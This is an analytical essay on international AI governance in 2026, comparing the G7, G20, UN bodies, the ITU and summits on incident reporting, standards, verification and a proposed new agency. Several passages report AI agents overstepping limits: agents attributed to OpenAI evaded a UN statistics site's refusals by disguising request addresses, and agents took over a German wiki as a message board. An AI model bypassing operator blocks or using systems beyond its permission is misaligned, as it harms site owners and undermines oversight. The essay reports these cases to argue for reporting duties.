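G7 governments have a good record of keeping their promises on AI. Kirton, whose research group in Toronto has scored them for years, puts average compliance with the summits' AI and quantum commitments at 74%, and at 76% for the United States. For the digital commitments made in Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025, the averages were 91% and 84%. These scores are much better than the companies' record after Seoul, but the G7's promises were easier to keep. Its leaders had mostly promised things their governments already intended to do, such as helping small businesses adopt AI, and nobody had asked them to give up anything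 valuable.

Before the G7 leaders met in Évian in June 2026, Kirton thought conditions favoured common rules for AI. Every member country wanted to protect children online, and a rule in one country works badly if a child can reach the same content through another. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than eight. He also expected the leaders to unite around staying ahead of China.

He came closest to being right about children, the subject of the leaders' clearest commitments. They left the newly updated reporting scheme out of their texts. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and is unlikely to sponsor a stricter version of the scheme.

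### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The most ambitious proposal for a small venue comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had just warned him in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up their work. The institute called the eventual outcome "highly uncertain", according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript by one of the MPs who questioned him (Byrne, 2026).

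Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact", which has nothing to do with the UN's Global Digital Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
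3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first describes a goal that no developer knows how to guarantee, so its value will depend on the tests behind it. The second overlaps with what companies promised in Seoul. The third goes further than the Seoul text, which let companies decide whether and how far to involve outsiders. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the latest budget adds £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals.

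The G20 is a better fit for frontier AI coordination than the G7 because China is a member. But its leaders work by consensus, and the United States has opposed new global governance of AI in every forum. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the meeting, but an AI compact without the country that has most of the frontier developers would be much less useful.

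| Date in 2027 | Meeting | Text on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May | Global Dialogue, New York | Common understandings |
| 21–22 June | AI summit, Geneva | Up to the Swiss hosts |
| September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Possible changes to the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 27–28 November | G20 leaders, Manchester | Manchester Compact |

The Manchester summit, whose date is given in the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), falls in the month by which António Guterres wants a multilateral framework on AI. Diplomats from the larger countries will therefore negotiate several texts on the same subject in one year. Britain could reduce the duplication by first taking its wording on incidents and independent checks to New York and Geneva, where more governments could comment on it.

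Britain is also asking others to accept principles it has not put into its own law. Its government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham can argue that one country's rules would do little about models built elsewhere. But the EU and California did not wait for international agreement, and they are where the Seoul promises now have legal force.

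## What each venue can deliver, function by function

Some of what Britain wants the G20 to agree on in November 2027 could be working by then, and some of it would take most of a decade. Below, "two years" means the end of 2028 and "five years" the end of 2031. These estimates assume that governments' aims stay roughly the same, and in particular that the United States continues to oppose new standing bodies for AI. A bad enough accident would shorten most of these estimates.

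### Two years, five years or a treaty

Shared science already works tolerably well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took about two months to publish an assessment of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its members separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do later, without predicting a severe loss of control or treating the uncertainty as a reason to relax. A foreign ministry without AI specialists can use such an assessment. The Panel and the summits' scientific report could both continue this work through 2028 without new powers, provided governments leave the Panel alone in their 2027 review. Neither can judge unreleased models because neither has access to them. The safety institutes could brief the Panel on their tests within five years if developers agreed, but only a treaty would give an international body a right of access.

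If the ITU's focus group on AI agents finishes its work in 2027, a study group could approve a first identity standard for agents by the end of 2028. If the study group deadlocks, that year's standards assembly could settle the matter. Tests of dangerous capabilities will have to come from the safety institutes. A common method for testing hacking skills is plausible within two years, since the institutes have already held joint exercises on cybersecurity. Tests involving biological weapons will probably take closer to five years, because governments hesitate to share the test questions.

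At the Global Dialogue in July, Costa Rica suggested building towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification, according to a UN transcript. Under mutual recognition, regulators in Tokyo would accept a test done in London without repeating it. This may matter more than a common text because it benefits developers, who would face one test instead of five. It requires an agreement between regulators, not a treaty, so the General Assembly has little to add. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN's advisory body, proposed an exchange to bring the standards organisations together. The ITU, ISO and IEC have since opened a shared database of AI standards, which covers part of the idea.

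Political commitments are the easiest to get. The Assembly's common understandings are due in May 2027, and the Swiss hosts could have a declaration in June. The ITU is slower because its members won't revise their main AI resolution until 2030, though its staff can collect pledges at any time. Getting a commitment worth having is harder, because the Seoul promises became enforceable only where legislatures wrote similar duties into law.

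A common form for incident reports and a contact list are also possible within two years. A legal duty on every country would need a treaty, for reasons given in the worked example below.

No venue is likely to produce binding limits on frontier AI by 2028, except possibly the Security Council. In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and it adopted resolution 1540 seven months later. A successor could require states to make their developers test whether a model helps with biological weapons, which would be close to the narrow agreement Dario Amodei asked the Council for. It would not need ratification, but any permanent member could veto it.

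That is a lot to hope for. AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he opposed international rules for AI. But Washington might see a resolution on terrorists and pathogens as closer to arms control than to AI regulation, and a year earlier he had himself wanted AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

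The General Assembly could produce a treaty against the same misuse in about five years, as it did with the cybercrime convention. Limits on how companies train their strongest models would require an agreement between at least the United States and China. The two could reach one without a UN venue, as Washington and Moscow did for most of their nuclear arms treaties.

Verification can't start until there are commitments to check, and compulsory inspection needs a treaty. But a government can invite inspectors without one, so two or three willing countries could test methods on each other's data centres within five years. The methods would have to show how much computing power a training run used without exposing the model. Researchers have proposed counting chips and having the chips record their work. As far as is publicly known, no two rival governments have tried either.

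| Function | ITU | General Assembly and its bodies | Summits, G7 and G20 | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Two years, on networks only | Working now | Working now | – |
| Common standards and tests | Two years for agent identity, five for publishing others' safety tests | Little role | Can ask for tests but not write them | Safety institutes: two years for hacking, about five for biology |
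| Incident reporting | Two years for a voluntary format | Two years for a contact list, new treaty for a duty | One year for company promises | National and EU law now |
| Political commitments | 2030 for a new resolution | One year | One year | – |
| Binding limits | New treaty | New treaty, about five years for a narrow one | None | Security Council within two years if nobody vetoes |
| Verification | New treaty | New treaty | None | Volunteer countries within five years |

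Safety institutes and legislatures, neither of which is part of the UN, do much of the work listed in this table. The venues can spread what these bodies produce, but would have much less to spread without them.

### What happened to UNCTAD

A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed time is about the simplest binding rule proposed for frontier AI. After the cases of 2026, its drafters still face the difficult questions of what counts as an incident and when the reporting period starts.

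Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, reports that the engineer Rowan Howard-Jones traced more than 16,000 scans of UNCTAD's public statistics site, made between 13 April and 19 June, to agents that OpenAI had very probably been running. The agents were looking for ordinary published figures. When the site refused requests, they got around the refusals, for instance by disguising the address they were requesting. Howard-Jones stopped short of calling this hacking, and told UNCTAD's security staff about one of these methods before publishing the findings on 26 September. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

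UNCTAD then disclosed that OpenAI had notified it, according to Arete News. It said the activity had not exposed confidential information or disrupted the service, but the UN's communications chief, Melissa Fleming, called the organisation a victim of a rogue AI model. Neither account gives the date of OpenAI's notice, so it is unclear whether the company or the engineer acted first. The public learned of the scans more than three months after they stopped.

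Before UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting, its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) had suggested that companies' voluntary disclosures about their AI systems could become mandatory once shared standards existed. That proposal concerned how the systems work, and the events of 2026 gave UNCTAD a reason to want mandatory disclosure of what they do as well.

Defining an incident by the damage it causes would leave this case out, since the scans did almost no damage. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has this weakness. Its reporting deadlines run from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health or property. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German wiki as a message board, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework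 within weeks* that none of the code's deadlines fits such an event. A definition based on conduct would do better, because it could cover any case in which an agent got past a block set by its operator or anyone else.

Setting the reporting deadline is harder, because deadlines normally run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that does not look will not become aware. By 2 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to find the rest, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). If it learned of the UNCTAD scans from that search, it could have met a 72-hour deadline while reporting them months after they happened. So a duty to report needs to come with a duty to keep and check records of what agents do.

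OpenAI accepts part of the case. After journalists exposed the takeover of the wiki, it said more transparency was needed about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* already offers a template with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. It covers what to record but not who must report, to whom or how soon. The G7's questionnaire for developers touches only lightly on incidents. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one company's full answer to whether it uses incident reports to identify risks is "yes". Specialists were discussing AI incidents before the summer, and The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, held an expert workshop on them with an OECD group in the run-up to a London conference in December 2025.

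### The same duty in three venues

Suppose governments want a rule requiring developers to tell a national authority within 72 hours of learning that one of their agents has bypassed a safeguard and reached someone else's system. The authority would then have to pass the report to the affected country.

| | ITU | General Assembly | AI summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A government or member company proposes a reporting format to a study group | The co-chairs put a clause in the common understandings, and a government follows with a draft resolution | The Swiss hosts put it in their draft and ask developers to sign |
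| Earliest date | Late 2028 | May 2027 for the clause, December 2027 for the resolution | June 2027 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Recommendation | Political promise |
| Who is covered | Anyone who chooses to use the format | All 193 states, and companies only through national law | Those who sign |
| Where it would stall | One government's objection in the study group | In Washington and Beijing, when it comes to passing a law | After the summit, with nobody to receive the reports |

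The ITU would probably drop the 72-hour deadline early, because a deadline for companies is regulation and putting one in a study group's draft would invite an objection from the United States. The group could still standardise the message's fields, how computers read it and how senders prove who they are. The ITU did something similar in 2011, when it adopted as a Recommendation the numbering system for known software flaws that security engineers had used since 1999. That system was American and already in use nearly everywhere, so the ITU's members had little to argue about. A format for AI incidents would go through most easily if the OECD template, or something like it, were already widely used.

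The General Assembly could keep the deadline, because its recommendations don't threaten any government. Costa Rica has already asked governments to work on compatible incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue. The Assembly could also ask governments to add AI contacts to the directory that came out of the UN's cyber talks, so that a victim's government would know whom to call. But the Dialogue covers only non-military AI, and the victim of an AI agent often cannot tell whether a company, an army or a criminal sent it.

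Turning the rule into a treaty would take much longer. If the Assembly voted in December 2027 to start negotiations and the talks moved as fast as those on cybercrime, it would adopt a text at the end of 2032, and ratification would take some years after that.

A summit could get the most specific promise soonest, because few developers would have to report, their chief executives have publicly asked for a reporting system, and the hosts need only their signatures. Britain could then take the same wording to Manchester. But summits have no office to which a company could send a report it had promised within 72 hours. The safety institutes could receive the reports if their governments agreed, although some companies would hesitate to report to a body that answers to a foreign government.

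The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident suggests that a binding treaty could come much faster than any of this. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Experts from the IAEA's member states drafted the convention in four weeks that summer. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it came into force a month later because it required the consent of only three states. It obliges a country to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any state that an accident may affect.

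That speed was possible partly because the Soviet Union, embarrassed by the accident, wanted the treaty as much as its neighbours did. The IAEA had also published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, which gave the experts a text to work from. Nobody has died from a runaway AI agent, and governments feel far less urgency about AI. But by 2028 they could agree on a voluntary form, definition and contact list, which would give negotiators a similar starting point if something worse happened.

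The United States and China have meanwhile made their own bilateral agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) presents both official announcements from late September. The governments agreed to a communication channel for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one, a difference that reflects Trump's wish to call the technology "super intelligence". The sentence about the channel doesn't define an incident in either text. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

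Days before, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. That threshold would exclude the incidents at UNCTAD and the German wiki, and probably the one at Hugging Face. The system would also do nothing for other countries, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists widening the talks to include them among the questions still to settle.

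A direct channel between the United States and China may not last. Their 2024 Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Still, because these two governments host most frontier developers, a working line between them would be more useful in the next emergency than a universal form that neither uses.

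### Why governments argue about venues

Since the same rule comes out differently in three places, governments have good reason to argue about the place before the rule. *Regime Shifting* (2004), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes how they did this with patents and copyright. In the 1980s the United States and European countries could not get stronger rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries had a majority. They moved the subject to trade talks, where they could bargain with access to their own markets, and obtained the TRIPS agreement of 1994. Developing countries then took their objections to bodies where they had more support, such as the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization. There they gathered arguments and competing rules and brought them back to the trade negotiations. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's members declared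 that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health.

Something similar is happening with AI. China seeks a majority in the General Assembly, while the United States prefers Pax Silica and direct talks, where it can bargain with its chips and models. The Center on International Cooperation saw three tracks moving at once in September 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal on incidents, and the UN's own processes. When Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", he was mostly arguing about venue, since he did not object that week to sharing best practice on safety.

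Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) for a set of bodies that deal with overlapping parts of one subject, with none in charge of the others. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, on which trade, farming and environmental bodies had all made rules. Negotiators in each body had to work around what the others had already decided, and they often left contradictions for governments to sort out later at home.

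Overlap between venues can be useful when each body does the part it is good at. For AI incidents, that might mean an OECD reporting form, contacts from the UN's cyber directory and an ITU standard for identifying the AI agent involved. Overlap does harm when several bodies do the same job and those they regulate can choose between them. For example, if several organisations certified frontier models and any certificate were enough, a developer in a hurry would go to the least demanding one.

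Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single AI body with scattered ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body would carry more weight, stop this kind of forum shopping and spare small countries the cost of attending a dozen meetings. But it would be slow to set up and hard to change, and it would have to choose between strict rules and a large membership. They concluded that a badly designed central body could do worse than scattered ones, because governments would be stuck with it. That still seems right in 2026, when nobody can say with confidence which capabilities a treaty should name. It is also a reason to keep formats and definitions compatible now, so that a later central body could adopt them.

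### From Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA

The IAEA is the best-known technical agency to come out of a political forum. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before it would discuss the idea. The Assembly endorsed the agency unanimously on 4 December 1954 but did not write its statute. The United States and seven friendly countries did most of the early drafting in Washington, and in 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. A conference of some 80 countries approved the statute in New York that October, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

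The IAEA opened three years and eight months after Eisenhower's speech and carried out its first inspection five years later. If an AI agency followed the same timetable after Guterres's appeal at Bridgetown in November 2026, it would open in the summer of 2030 and first inspect a data centre in 2035.

An AI agency would start from a weaker position than the IAEA did. When Eisenhower proposed the IAEA, the United States led in nuclear technology, and governments accepted safeguards partly because they came with reactors, fuel and training. Today, such an agency would face opposition from the country that leads in AI and would have nothing of its own to offer.

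The IAEA was a second attempt. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA was far more modest, and most countries cared mainly about the help it offered with nuclear technology. Most UN members want the same kind of help with AI. An AI agency could offer countries access to models and computing power in exchange for decent safeguards, if the American and Chinese governments ever agreed to supply that access. They might do so separately before doing so together, since each already courts developing countries with offers of technology.

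### A small group drafts and the UN widens

Banking has a more recent parallel to the 1950s sequence, in which a few countries drafted and many approved. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. The task force, which has no treaty, began with 16 members and published 40 recommendations within a year. Regional bodies spread the recommendations, the Security Council urged every state to follow them in 2005, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to them.

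An AI version could start from the narrower of the two summit tracks that Velasco and colleagues recommend, supported by a durable secretariat. Britain's group might write the incident form in 2027, the General Assembly might endorse it that December, and the ITU could publish the technical format in 2028, each a kind of task that the body has already shown it can do.

Governments outside the group would reasonably object that they were receiving a finished text. The UN advisory body's survey found that seven countries took part in every AI initiative it sampled, while 118 took part in none. The Group of 77 could delay an endorsement in the General Assembly for months or attach conditions to it.

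The drafters could respond by giving the Assembly at least one round of amendments and by paying for the staff that poorer countries would need to apply the text. An incident form can still work after many amendments, but a threshold for dangerous capabilities might not, so this method suits the simpler functions best. It also lacks the financial pressure that made the banking rules spread. The task force publicly lists countries that ignore it, which makes foreign banks wary of them, whereas ignoring an AI summit does not yet cost anyone money.

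### Certifying regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) supply the missing pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international AI organisation that would certify countries, and not companies or models. It would work roughly like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government regulates its AI developers.
2. The organisation audits each government against them, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities.
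3. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also refuse to sell them advanced chips and other things that developers need.

The organisation could be small because national regulators would continue to handle the models. The proposal leaves out military AI. Several countries could begin without a treaty by inspecting each other's regulators and recognising each other's certificates, and five years seems a reasonable guess for that. The trade restrictions would need national laws, and governments would have to defend them under World Trade Organization rules.

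The scheme puts pressure on the wrong countries. A ban on American AI would hurt almost any importer more than it would hurt the United States, which also has no national frontier-model regulator to audit. Kenya or Chile would feel the pressure, but they have no frontier developers.

Its supporters could reply that a big enough market has some influence even on American companies. Developers already comply with the EU's AI Act to sell there. If the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and a few others recognised one certificate, American companies might ask the US government to qualify for it so that they face one set of rules abroad. That is plausible for products on sale, but the agents in the summer's incidents came out of training and testing. A certificate would also be only as reliable as the regulator behind it, as the 737 MAX showed.

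### A new agency

In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the strongest AI systems. It would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict how widely companies could deploy them. In 2024 the UN's advisory body considered such an agency premature, but said governments might need one with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious.

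Only a body of this kind could combine all six functions. It could have a mandate for AI as a whole, which the ITU lacks, and permanent technical staff, which the Assembly's bodies lack. A treaty could give it the right to enter data centres.

A new agency would also need money at a bad time. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, approved another 73 job cuts in September 2026 because the United States was withholding its funding (Langrand, 2026, Geneva Solutions). If the United States refused to join the new agency, it would start without the largest contributor and without authority over most frontier developers.

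A new agency would be easier to fund than to give authority. The UK AI Security Institute runs on about £66 million a year, so half a dozen willing governments could pay for an agency of useful size. But governments that founded one now would probably give it only the weak powers they can currently agree on, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that early designs tend to last.

The IAEA's history suggests that an agency's initial limits need not be permanent. Its founders gave it modest safeguards in 1957, and governments extended them with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and again with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Founders of an AI agency could make expansion easier by requiring a review every few years, or they could start with a small office under the General Assembly and turn it into an agency later. But the IAEA's members mostly strengthened it after alarming events. France and China tested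 nuclear bombs in the years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The incidents of 2026 have so far led to a telephone line between two capitals and many proposals.
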